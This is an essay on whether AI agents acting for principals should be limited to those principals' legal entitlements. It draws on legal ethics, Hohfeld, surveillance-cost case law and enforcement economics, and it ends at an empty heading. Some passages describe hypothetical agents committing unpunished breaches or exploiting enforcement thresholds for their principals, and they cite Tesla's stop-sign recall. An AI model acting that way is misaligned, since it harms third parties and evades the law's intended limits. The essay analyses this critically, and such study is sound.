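# Legal permissions made for human capacities and used by AI agents at scale

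## Legal entitlement as the limit on what an agent may do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as filing a form, buying goods or sending a letter. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. The term comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others, and AI developers now use it too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its model Claude should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests Claude should only take into account, such as a third party to a conversation.

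Agents deal with the law in ordinary work. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up whose founder leaves most of the early work to agents. One agent buys market data under a contract, and if the data never arrive, it may demand the money back or go to court. Another negotiates an intellectual property licence and signs a non-disclosure agreement. Kolt calls such agents "consumers of law". They have no legal personality, so in practice the rights they use are the founder's or the company's.

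A natural limit on such an agent is the entitlement boundary, the rule that it may pursue its principal's legal entitlements and nothing beyond them. A legal entitlement is something that the law, fairly interpreted, gives a person a right, liberty or power to do or have.

Some writing on AI already proposes a similar rule. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, conclude that developers should train an agent to be loyal to its principal except where an action would break the law. They object to developers adding further limits. For example, an agent that declines to give information about a competitor's product deprives the user of a benefit that a loyal human agent would have provided. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that agents refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the principal.

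A limit set by the principal's legal entitlements forbids an agent from doing anything outside them, which is fairly easy to accept. It also permits the agent to do everything inside them, which is a much larger claim. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways developers could build legal rules into AI systems and calls the result a "lower bound" that other safeguards can supplement, whereas someone who treats legal entitlement as the whole limit adds no other safeguards.

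### Why lawyers serve as the model

People have argued for two centuries about how hard one person may push on behalf of another, and much of that argument concerns lawyers. A lawyer serves one side, but lawsuits, contracts and formal demands also affect people who never hired the lawyer and may never have agreed to anything. Lord Brougham, defending Caroline, the wife of George IV, against charges of adultery, declared that an advocate "knows but one person in all the world", the client, and must save that client whatever the harm to others. American lawyers have a milder slogan. W. Bradley Wendel, in *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers*, bets that nine out of ten of them would sum up their role as "zealous advocacy within the bounds of the law". The phrase comes from a 1969 code of the American Bar Association, which dropped it from its rules in 1983.

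An AI agent is in a similar position. It works for one party, it can send the demand or draft the complaint, and the principal will not check every step. Agency law addresses this lack of checking with the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies this duty to AI.

The comparison between lawyers and AI agents is imperfect. An American lawyer may turn away almost any client and can lose their licence for misconduct, while an AI agent on general sale has no licence. Human agents are also liable for their own breaches of the law. According to O'Keefe and colleagues in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, agency law developed on the assumption of this liability, which stopped principals from profiting by shifting harm onto outsiders through an agent. An AI agent has no such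 liability, so any limits it observes have to come from its design or from the people who use it.

### What a client wants and what a client has a right to

Wendel's *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) gives the fullest defence of legal entitlement as the limit on what a lawyer may do. The book starts from what legal ethicists call the Standard Conception. On that view, a lawyer should advance the client's interests within the law and ignore the morality of the client's cause so long as the cause and methods are lawful, and a lawyer who does both deserves no moral blame. Wendel keeps much of this but argues that lawyers should advance the client's legal entitlements rather than the client's interests.

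Limiting an agent to the client's legal entitlements, rather than the client's interests, rules out much familiar practice. Stephen Pepper, another writer on legal ethics, imagined a factory under a regulation that bans discharging more than 0.050 grams of ammonia per litre into groundwater, where the regulator ignores violations below 0.075. The factory has an interest in discharging 0.07 or more, and could get away with 0.07, but it is entitled to discharge no more than 0.050. Wendel treats loopholes and an opposing lawyer's mistakes the same way. A client can benefit from them, but is not legally entitled to a gain that comes from a malfunction of the legal system.

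The slogan about zealous advocacy treats the client's wishes as the basis for the lawyer's work and the law as an external limit on it. Wendel argues that the limit is internal to the lawyer's role, because the lawyer has authority to act only on the client's legal entitlements. A lawyer acting as an agent can have no rights greater than those entitlements and the rights that agency law confers (Wendel, 2007, *Moral Judgment and Professional Legitimation*). The lawyer therefore has to find adequate support in the law for what the client proposes, and can't rely on the fact that nothing will stop the client. Riedl and Desai's formula for AI, loyalty except where an act is illegal, is closer to treating the law as an external limit.

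All this depends on reading the law fairly, and Wendel grants that legal texts leave room for argument. A ban on vehicles in a park may or may not cover an ambulance or a pushchair, but it clearly covers a sports car. In court, a lawyer may assert an entitlement that is merely arguable, because an opponent will attack it and a judge will decide. Nobody performs that check when a lawyer gives private advice or structures a deal, so the lawyer has less latitude there to rely on a strained reading. An AI agent does most of its work, such as sending demands and accepting terms, without a judge, so the stricter standard seems right for it.

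Wendel gives legal entitlement this much weight for a political reason. People who share a society disagree about what is fair, often without anyone being foolish or wicked, but they still need common rules to live and work together. Because they cannot wait until everybody agrees, they can set up procedures that hear the competing sides and treat them with roughly equal respect, then accept the outcome as a settlement for the time being. Wendel therefore sees law as a collective achievement that lets people live in peace despite profound disagreements. An entitlement has a standing that a wish lacks because the community conferred it through a process in which the other side also took part, and because a weak party can assert it against a strong one.

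A lawyer who set aside the client's entitlements in favour of a private view of justice would reopen the disagreement that the law had settled. Wendel applies this even to laws he dislikes. He regards the Copyright Term Extension Act, which lengthened existing copyrights to the benefit of companies like Disney, as a stupid law and a gift to a few firms. A lawyer may lobby against such a law or challenge it in court, but may not advise a client as if it did not exist. Wendel also holds that once a lawyer has taken a case, moral qualms about the client's goals are irrelevant to the duty to pursue them by lawful means. Simon (2012), in *Authoritarian Legal Ethics*, objects that this view weakens the lawyer's responsibility to justice.

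The argument applies fairly well to AI, at least at first. Kolt and colleagues point out that private companies write the documents that shape a model's conduct, mostly without public participation, while democratic legislation ideally comes from transparent and accountable institutions. If it is presumptuous for one lawyer to impose personal morality on a few dozen clients, it is more presumptuous for a company to do the same to every user of its agent. An agent that keeps to its principal's entitlements at least relies on decisions that the public had some chance to influence.

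### Claim-rights, liberties and powers

"Entitlement" covers several different things, and the differences matter once somebody uses entitlements by the thousand. The American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld drew the standard distinctions. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, separated the relations between people that lawyers run together under the word "right". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* lists four, of which claim-rights, liberties and powers are the ones an agent can actively use or enforce. (The fourth is immunity, which protects a person's legal position from being changed by someone else.)

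A claim-right is a right that another person do something or refrain from doing it. A householder who has hired a painter has a claim-right that the painter paint the house, and the painter has the matching duty. Most people never enforce many of their claim-rights, such as those over a small refund, a late parcel or an overcharge on a phone bill. An agent that pursues every one of them asks nobody for more than they already owe, but a company that staffs its complaints desk for the few customers who usually write will struggle to respond when everyone with a claim does.

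A person has a liberty to do something when they have no duty to others not to do it. Hohfeld called this a "privilege". For example, a person is at liberty to walk down a public street. Nobody has to help the walker, and other people may get in the way, within the limits set by the rules against assault and false imprisonment. The liberty doesn't limit how many people use it or how often. One person may walk the street once or all day, and so may ten thousand others. Each of them is still within the law when the street is too full for anyone to move. Nobody has a claim that any one walker stay away, so nobody can reduce the numbers by refusing permission.

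A legal power is the ability to change legal relations by a deliberate act, such as making a will. Accepting a seller's offer puts both sides under new duties. Filing a lawsuit means that a defendant who may never have dealt with the plaintiff must respond or risk losing by default. Using powers at scale can therefore create many new burdens, whereas using claim-rights at scale only demands performance of duties that already exist.

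A person can have the legal power to do something without being entitled to do it. Under the old English rule of market overt, a thief could make a buyer the lawful owner of stolen goods by selling them in an open market. The thief had a legal power to sell the goods, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would be odd to say that the thief had a right to. Similarly, if an AI agent discovers a procedure that has a useful legal effect, its principal is not necessarily entitled to use it.

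Everyday rights usually combine several of these relations. A creditor has a claim to payment, a liberty to collect the debt or leave it, and a power to forgive it. An agent instructed to recover all outstanding debts will claim payment every time and may never consider leaving a debt uncollected or forgiving it.

### The same permission with a different user

Suppose a lease obliges the landlord to repair any defect that the tenant reports. A tired tenant who gets home at 7 p.m. reports the broken boiler but puts up with the sticking window. An AI agent with the same lease and a set of photographs can report every defect that night, in the correct form, and send a reminder as soon as each deadline passes. The terms of the lease are the same, but the tenant's energy and budget no longer limit the number of reports, because the agent does not tire and spends very little on each additional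 letter.

Whether legal entitlement is still a sound limit depends on how much that change matters, and Kolt thinks it could matter a great deal. Legislators and judges made existing law for human beings and their organisations. Agents that comply with it faithfully could still do serious social harm through huge numbers of rapid decisions, each harmless alone. Kolt quotes a thought experiment by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI with all the world's financial information and laws, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find novel exploits, some beyond human understanding.

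Kolt also notes, in reply, that corporations and governments have had more than human capacities for centuries, and that lawmakers have had to cope with them. Kolt calls the record "mixed", which seems fair. But corporations have generally had to pay employees to write their letters and lawyers to file their suits. Copies of one AI model also tend to act alike. Askell and colleagues advise Claude to imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, because its choices about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". When a widely used agent decides to use an obscure procedure, the decision may apply to every principal in the same situation, rather than to one case as a lawyer's would.

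Friction, partial enforcement and restraint have always held people back alongside the written law. Friction is the money, time, skill or effort that an act requires, which limits how often people do it. Where friction protects an interest that no law mentions, the legal scholar Harry Surden calls it a latent structural constraint. Enforcement is normally partial, meaning that authorities detect and pursue only some breaches of a rule. Restraint is a person's choice not to use a right that they have and are able to use, as when a creditor lets a friend's debt go. Conduct that no law yet addresses is a separate problem, because the agent then has only a default permission, which exists because no rule forbids the act. Wendel's argument from settled disagreement is much weaker there, since the law has not yet settled the disagreement.

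## Costs that limit conduct without being written into law

Friction is the easiest of the unwritten limits to study, because researchers can often put a price on it. In *Structural Rights in Privacy*, Surden (2007) explains how a cost can limit conduct as a legal rule would, and what happens when the cost falls. Surden writes mostly about privacy but finds the same pattern in copyright, where lawmakers could rely on the expense of copying a book to limit copying until photocopiers and the internet removed that expense.

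Surden starts from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that four things regulate behaviour: law, markets, social norms, and the physical and technical state of the world, which Surden calls structure. All four work by making some acts more costly. Law does this when it threatens drivers with a fine for speeding, and structure does it when a computer prevents a car from going faster than 100 miles per hour.

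In Hohfeld's terms, if everyone has a duty not to read my papers, I have a claim-right that they not read them. Surden observes that I am in much the same position if nobody has that duty but reading my papers would take more money or effort than anyone will spend. He calls this protection a "constraint-right".

Explicit structural constraints are built deliberately, such as a fence that keeps people off land or encryption that keeps them out of a file. Latent structural constraints are by-products of the technology of the time. Before courts put their files online, anyone who wanted a stranger's Social Security number from a lawsuit had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through possibly thousands of pages. This was lawful because the files were public, but it was too much work to do routinely. The protection disappeared when courts put searchable documents on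 public websites, although no legislature had changed the rules on who could read them.

A structural constraint can protect people better than a law. A law's deterrent effect is roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty, and some people will always take the risk. When an act is difficult or expensive enough, nearly everyone is stopped, even without police. But this protection lasts only as long as the technology stays the same, and it tends to disappear suddenly. Surden calls its loss a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a statute. People lose the same protection in both cases, but a repeal requires somebody to propose it and a legislature to vote.

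Such costs change what we can infer about the entitlement boundary from the absence of a prohibition. While a cost prevents an act, lawmakers have little reason to think about it. Surden therefore warns against assuming that they considered an unprotected interest and decided to leave it unprotected. Wendel argued for deferring to legal entitlements because they settle real disagreements through a fair procedure, but people may never have disagreed about an act that was too expensive for anyone to do.

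### A simple model of cost and use

Suppose that a million people hold the same permission. Each of them can use it once, and does so only if its value to them exceeds the cost of using it. Their values range evenly from 0 to 100 dollars. If the cost is c dollars, the number of uses is

1,000,000 × (100 − c) / 100

When the cost of using the permission falls from 95 dollars to 1 dollar, the number of people who use it rises from 50,000 to 990,000, almost twenty times as many.

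Use is most sensitive to cost when few people already use the permission. Lowering the cost from 95 dollars to 90 doubles the number of uses, while lowering it from 50 to 45 raises the number by only a tenth. Above 100 dollars, nobody uses the permission. This is close to the situation Surden describes, and it is hard to plan for because lawmakers have no past use from which to estimate how much use there will be at 1 dollar.

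The extra uses may well be good, but we can't judge that from their number alone. If the cost is wasted effort rather than a fee that somebody else receives, holders gain a total of 125,000 dollars when the cost is 95 dollars and about 49 million dollars when it is 1 dollar. The fall in cost therefore adds 940,000 uses and about 48.9 million dollars of gains, or 52 dollars per extra use. If each use also causes a fixed loss to someone else, the fall in cost does more good than harm when that loss is below 52 dollars, and more harm than good when it is above that.

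The model leaves out a lot. Real values are rarely spread evenly, and if most people value a permission at a dollar or two, nearly all the growth in its use comes when the cost gets close to zero. The cost also varies between people. A cost of 95 dollars may stop a poor person with an urgent need but not a rich person with a passing whim, so it is a poor way to limit a permission to important uses. Many people don't know what permissions they have, whereas an agent can look them up. The model also ignores restraint, since it counts everyone who would gain from using a permission as using it.

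The most important omission is that an agent can act more than once for each holder. A person who needs an afternoon for each public records request will probably make only one. An agent can repeat the request every week and look for other records to request. If 990,000 agents each act ten times, there are still only a million holders, but there are 9.9 million uses, 198 times the original number. Later uses are probably worth less to the holder than the first, but each only has to be worth more than a dollar.

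### What happened when surveillance became cheap

The best-documented fall in the cost of using a permission is in American police surveillance. Police officers, like anyone else, could watch people in public. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and police generally need a warrant for a search. But following somebody down a public road did not count as a search, so officers could do it as often as their budgets allowed.

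In 1989 the Supreme Court recognised that the difficulty of gathering public records can protect privacy. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the FBI for a businessman's "rap sheet", a list of his arrests, charges and convictions. The Court allowed the FBI to withhold it, even though much of the information on a rap sheet is already public in some courthouse or police station. It saw a great difference between records scattered around the country and a computerised summary in one place, and held that people have a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of the scattered records. The decision interpreted a privacy exemption in that Act, so it did not stop private companies from collecting the same records.

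In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the first of the tracking cases, officers hid a radio transmitter, or "beeper", in a container of chloroform and used its signal to help them follow a suspect's car. The Court held that this was not a search, because anyone could have seen the car on the road. The defendant objected that such a rule would let the police watch any citizen 24 hours a day. The Court replied that if such "dragnet-type" practices ever appeared, different constitutional principles might apply.

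In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices held that this was a search. Five relied on the physical trespass of attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the other four, relied on the length of the tracking, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined the majority, agreed with him about the length. Before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.

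Alito gave no cost figures. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated them for an investigation like the one in *Jones*. The title comes from Alito's joke that the eighteenth-century equivalent of GPS tracking would have been a very small constable hidden in a coach.

| Method of tracking | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $184,800 | $275.00 |
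| Beeper, followed by one car | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $30 | $0.04 |

Most of these costs are wages. Bankston and Soltani estimate that an FBI agent costs about 50 dollars an hour, and assume that covert pursuit takes five agents in five cars, so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. With a beeper, two agents in one car are enough, but they have to stay on duty the whole time. Two agents need an hour to install a GPS device and another to remove it, which costs 200 dollars, plus a monthly service fee of 40 dollars. Once the device is on the car, another day of tracking that month costs nothing.

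The estimates leave out the equipment and the time that agents spend reviewing the data, which probably makes GPS look cheaper than it was. But including them would not close the gap, because five-car pursuit costs 770 times as much as GPS tracking. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use at the time of *Jones*. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following that many people with five agents each would have taken 15,000 agents, even with no allowance for sleep or other work, and the bureau had 13,785.

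Phone records reduced the effort further. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, and it repeated Alito's point about the difficulty and cost of older methods. An officer with a GPS device has to choose whom to track in advance, but the records gave police the new ability to choose a suspect afterwards and look up where he went, because phone companies keep location records on all their customers.

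The latest case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns a search that starts with a place instead of a suspect. Police investigating a bank robbery used a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to supply data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the bank. Google received its first such warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Low cost was probably not the only cause of this growth, since police departments also had to hear about the technique. But the number grew even though officers had to persuade a magistrate each time.

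In *Chatrie*, the Court held that the Fourth Amendment applies to a person's phone location records however short the period, rejecting the government's argument that two hours of data were too little to count as a search. It sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. In *Jones*, Alito had thought short tracking was acceptable and four weeks was not, so his test depended on the amount of surveillance. The Court has now dropped that threshold for phone location data.

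Alito dissented, complaining that the majority's rule now depended on whether a new technology lets the police get location information easily. He also pointed out that the police can still get bank records without a warrant, although card payments may reveal as much about a person's life as their movements do. The second criticism seems fair, because the courts have replaced the lost protection for location data but not for every kind of record that computers have made easy to collect and search.

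### Kerr's theory of how courts respond

Orin Kerr (2011), a scholar of criminal procedure, described this pattern shortly before *Jones* in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*. He argues that when technology or social practice changes the balance of power between the police and the people they investigate, courts change the rules to restore it. Kerr starts from an imaginary "Year Zero", in which neither criminals nor the police have tools. Officers can watch people in public, question witnesses, search houses and make arrests. Each new tool then helps one side or the other. Kerr compares judges to drivers trying to keep a constant speed over hills, who press the accelerator on the way up and ease off on the way down.

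Courts have made these adjustments in both directions. The car made evidence harder for the police to obtain, so courts let them search cars without the warrant they would need for a house. Thermal imagers let the police learn about the inside of a house from the street, and the Supreme Court required a warrant to use them this way. Kerr argues that many Fourth Amendment rules that look arbitrary side by side make sense as a series of such corrections.

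Kerr also thinks judges are right to do this. Justices with very different philosophies can agree to keep an existing balance without agreeing on how much privacy people should have. According to Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr now regards equilibrium-adjustment as the Supreme Court's "adopted methodology", citing *Carpenter* and a 2014 decision that requires a warrant to search an arrested person's phone.

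Some of the case law fits Kerr's theory badly. When the Court restricted thermal imagers in 2001, it suggested that it might not restrict a device "in general public use". On Kerr's theory, a common device can upset the balance as much as a rare one, or more. If courts followed the Court's suggestion, people could lose a protection because the tool that defeats it had become common.

Judges who want to restore a balance also need a way to measure how far it has shifted. The law professor Paul Ohm proposed that solving a crime should take as long, on average, as it did in the past. Bankston and Soltani prefer to measure the cost in dollars, and suggest that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. This rule fits the cases, since the Court allowed the beeper, which cost somewhat less than half as much as five-car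 pursuit, while 28 days of GPS tracking cost about a three-hundredth as much as the beeper. Under this rule, judges also don't have to ask what people expect the police to be able to do, which most people can only guess.

Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of baseline seems to me a bigger problem.

The rule compares each technique with the one before it, so police could adopt two techniques in a row, each five times cheaper than the last, without breaking it, even though together they would cut the cost by a factor of 25. Costs that fall gradually, as computing costs usually do, could escape the rule entirely.

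Adjustment also takes time. Kerr advises the Supreme Court to wait until the uses of a new technology have settled, because a court that rules earlier is likely to get the balance wrong. But 29 years passed between *Knotts* and *Jones*, and during that time the leading precedent suggested that people had no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. An officer who asked only whether GPS tracking was lawful had good reason to think it was.

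In July 2025, before the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie*, Google began storing location histories on users' own devices. It told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. In Surden's terms, Google had put an explicit constraint where a latent one used to be.

Courts have less room to adjust most of the permissions that an AI agent will use than they have under the Fourth Amendment, which restrains only the government. The amendment bans "unreasonable" searches and seizures, and that word gives judges a good deal of freedom. A lease that requires the landlord to repair every reported defect gives them much less, however easy it becomes to report one.

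### Which costs did anyone rely on?

One objection is that most friction is accidental. Nobody kept court records on paper in order to hide Social Security numbers. If no lawmaker relied on an obstacle, its disappearance does not obviously make a lawful act less acceptable. And if every obstacle counted as a protection, any invention that removed one would take away somebody's rights.

Surden accepts much of this. Society's dependence on latent constraints is usually a by-product of the technology of the time, and the constraints block harmless and useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. One of Surden's examples is the radio tag, a small chip that identifies a product to a scanner several feet away. A shop could use these tags to charge for a full trolley without unpacking it, which would save customers much of the five and a half minutes that, by one estimate, they spent at a supermarket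 checkout. Nobody has an interest in keeping the queue, but the same tags could let a stranger find out what is in a closed briefcase, which people do have an interest in preventing.

Surden therefore asks policymakers to work out which cost a technology reduces, which unwanted acts that cost was preventing, and how else they could prevent those acts without restricting other acts. This is good advice for a legislature that can write a new rule, but it is less help to someone deciding whether an existing permission depended on a cost. The cases and examples above suggest some signs that it did.

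The clearest sign that a permission relied on a cost is that lawmakers or judges mentioned the cost when they allowed the act. In *Knotts*, the Court allowed police to track a suspect with a beeper but expressly left the question of mass surveillance undecided, so nobody could fairly read the decision as permission to track everyone. Such statements are rare because people seldom notice an unwritten limit while it is working, so their absence is weak evidence that nobody relied on the cost.

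Neighbouring rules are often better evidence of why lawmakers left something unregulated. If the law forbids the easy ways of getting a result but not the difficult one, lawmakers probably left that one out because it was difficult. For example, if the law stops strangers from opening a briefcase but has no rule about reading its contents through the leather, lawmakers probably didn't decide that this was acceptable. No comparable rules protect the checkout queue, so the same reasoning doesn't apply there.

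It also matters whom the cost protected. A phone company that overcharges its customers may well rely on few of them complaining, and may even budget on that basis. But the company already owes them the money, so the effort of complaining protected only its breach, and its reliance deserves little weight. People whose details are in old court files are in a different position, because they owe nothing to those who search the files.

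Surden's comparison with repeal suggests another check: whether legislators would have argued over repealing a statute that imposed the same limit as the cost did. They would surely have repealed a law that required five minutes of queueing without an argument, but they would have argued about a law that kept financial details in court files out of easy reach. People will tend to imagine the legislature agreeing with them, so this check works best alongside evidence from actual rules and decisions.

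People's reactions after a cost falls are also evidence, as when five justices objected to month-long GPS tracking. But this evidence comes late, and people protest as loudly over losing an unfair advantage as over losing a reasonable protection.

Many of these limits hinder both harmful and useful conduct. Paper court files were hard to search, which helped keep the Social Security numbers in them private but also made it hard for a tenant to find out how often a landlord had been sued. A court can protect the numbers and still help the tenant by putting the files online with the numbers blacked out. Filing fees similarly discourage both weak and strong lawsuits.

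An AI agent could apply the same signs to the instructions it receives. Suppose a principal asks it to check three years of phone bills against the contract and claim back every overcharge. The effort this used to take protected only a company in breach, so the loss of that protection gives the agent no reason to hold back. Suppose the principal then asks for a file on every household in the street, compiled from public court, property and licensing records. Each record may be open to anyone, but the neighbours owe the principal nothing, and in *Reporters Committee* the Supreme Court treated the difficulty of compiling such a file as a protection worth keeping.

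## Laws written in the expectation of partial enforcement

Many breaches of the law go unpunished, which Kolt attributes to enforcers' limited attention and staff. Kolt and colleagues observe that lawmakers often anticipate this. An AI agent could take advantage of partial enforcement by finding out which breaches nobody punishes and committing them for its principal, or by detecting and pursuing every small breach that other people commit. The entitlement boundary forbids an agent to break the law even when nobody will punish the breach, but allows it to pursue other people's breaches, however small, wherever the law lets its principal complain or sue.

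### Why legislatures accept unpunished breaches

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard explanation of partial enforcement in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his model, a person who is indifferent to risk breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment times the fine. Offences harm other people, and catching and punishing offenders costs money. The best policy minimises the total of the harm and the spending, and it usually leaves some offences unpunished.

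Suppose a patrol car costs a town 600 dollars a day, and each case of speeding does 2 dollars of harm on average. The first patrol prevents 1,000 cases a day, the second another 400 and the third another 150. The second patrol prevents 800 dollars of harm a day, which is more than it costs, but the third would prevent only 300 dollars. The town should therefore run two patrols and tolerate the speeding that remains.

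The town can also get more deterrence from the same patrols by raising the fine. A 5 per cent chance of a 200-dollar fine has the same expected cost as a 100 per cent chance of a 10-dollar fine, and it takes far fewer officers to enforce. *Speed Limit* (2023) notes that authorities who cannot supervise drivers closely usually turn to heavy penalties, though it suggests that more enforcement might work better.

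A fine set high to make up for weak enforcement is the right size only while the police catch few offenders. If they catch one speeding driver in twenty, a 200-dollar fine amounts to an expected penalty of 10 dollars. If cameras caught every speeding driver and the fine stayed the same, the expected penalty would rise to 200 dollars, even though nobody had voted for the increase.

Legislatures also write rules that cover more conduct than they want to punish. A speed limit is meant to prevent dangerous driving, but danger depends on the road, the weather and the driver, and is much harder to prove than a speed above 30 miles per hour. A 30 mph limit also covers harmless driving at 33 on an empty road, and lawmakers rely on officers to ignore that. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that such laws rest on implicit assumptions of leniency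 and discretion. Even red-light cameras often have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

### Is an unpoliced breach a permission?

In Pepper's example of a factory that discharges ammonia, the legal limit is 0.050 grams per litre, but the US Environmental Protection Agency ignores discharges between that limit and 0.075. The example shows how a tolerated breach can look like a permission. Kruse, in *The Jurisprudential Turn in Legal Ethics*, notes that in the same example a first violation below 1.5 grams per litre, thirty times the limit, leads only to a warning. The factory could therefore discharge 0.074 indefinitely, and almost 1.5 once, without paying anything.

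The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know the law must look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences. On that view, the factory may discharge 0.074. Kruse grants that predicting what officials will do helps lawyers advise clients, who want to know what will happen to them. But it works strangely as an account of what clients have a right to do, because the factory's rights would grow whenever the agency lost inspectors.

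In Hohfeld's terms, the factory is at liberty to discharge 0.074 only if it has no duty to stay at or below 0.050, and the agency's inaction doesn't remove that duty. The agency can start pursuing violations of 0.06 tomorrow without changing the regulation. Many American environmental statutes also let private citizens sue polluters whom the agency has left alone. The factory would have the liberty if the agency had the legal power to grant exemptions and had given it a permit for 0.075. An agent should therefore check whether someone with the authority to change the duty has done so.

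The agency may have good reasons for its tolerance. Meters are imprecise, and a factory that aims for 0.045 will sometimes exceed 0.050 by accident, so the tolerance protects factories that are trying to comply. But if 1,000 similar factories average 0.045 and AI agents then start running them all at 0.074, total ammonia discharge rises by 64 per cent, although the regulation is the same and the agency sees no violation it would pursue. Kruse makes a similar point about lawyers. If an industry's lawyers regularly advise clients about the limits of enforcement, the law's practical effect will match those limits instead of its intended scope.

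People seem to exploit such thresholds less precisely than a machine could. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, studied Finland, where speeding fines jump and start to depend on income once a driver exceeds the limit by more than 20 km/h. Kaila found no cluster of drivers just below that point, although Becker's model predicts one. Perhaps drivers don't know where the threshold is, or don't watch the speedometer closely enough. An agent that controls a factory's valves and has read the agency's guidance would have neither problem, so a tolerance that did little harm under human managers could do much more harm under agents.

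Kruse argues that lawyers should enable clients to decide for themselves how strictly to comply with a law, based on whether they think it is legitimate. This is a reasonable argument for telling a factory manager what the agency does about a reading of 0.06, but a weaker one for letting an agent open the valve, because the agent would then be carrying out the breach itself.

Engineers working on self-driving cars discovered early that refusing to commit tolerated breaches can cause problems. In a 2009 test, one of Google's cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other cars to stop completely, and their drivers kept edging forward. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, the project's lead software engineer, told Reuters that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 miles per hour because driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic could be dangerous.

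American regulators have been less tolerant of such breaches by software. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because an experimental feature let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Human drivers do this every day, usually without getting a ticket. An officer can overlook one driver's rolling stop as a lapse, but Tesla's software would have repeated it at every suitable junction.

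A fair reading of traffic law removes some of the difficulty. Many American states let drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, so a car that waits behind a broken-down lorry for an hour is following a stricter rule than the law sets. The law makes no such exception for ordinary speeding. If nearly everyone exceeds a limit and the road has few crashes, *Speed Limit* suggests raising the limit, which would let a car programmed to obey it keep up with the traffic.

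*The Law-Following AI Framework* recommends that a standard for law-following AI assume some breaches will occur, as the legal system does for people. It compares a law-following AI to a generally law-abiding professional who commits occasional violations. The expectation of breaches is a good reason to monitor and correct agents, but it doesn't excuse a developer who plans the violations in advance.

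### A speed limit turned into code

An agent that pursues other people's breaches must first decide what counts as one breach. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, shows how hard this can be. They gave 52 programmers a record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route, and had each write a program to find the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point. The speed data came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and the students had two weeks to write their programs.

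Three groups of students wrote programs to issue speeding tickets from sensor readings of the same drive. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. Programs written to the letter of the law were especially likely to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. Ars Technica notes that most officers allow drivers 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit before they consider a ticket.

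The letter of a speed limit doesn't settle whether ten minutes of continuous speeding is one offence or many. If a sensor takes a reading every second, those ten minutes produce 600 readings above the limit, but a program that issues 600 tickets is no more faithful to the text than a program that issues one. Legislators had little reason to settle the question, because an officer with a speed gun sees only part of the drive and usually writes one ticket. Programmers who tried to follow the law's intent also had to invent a number, for how much speeding to tolerate.

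The car also exceeded the limit on hills when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit. A strict program would fine the driver for this, although few people would blame them. Conversely, Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014) found in *The letter versus the spirit of the law* that people may consider someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law while keeping to its letter.

After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one said no, and she would agree if she could secretly exempt herself. The experiment covered only one commute and 52 students, so it can't establish how many tickets would be right. But the results varied enough to support the researchers' advice that somebody with rule-making authority should decide these details, and that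 governments should be wary of leaving them to outside contractors.

### Pursuing every small breach

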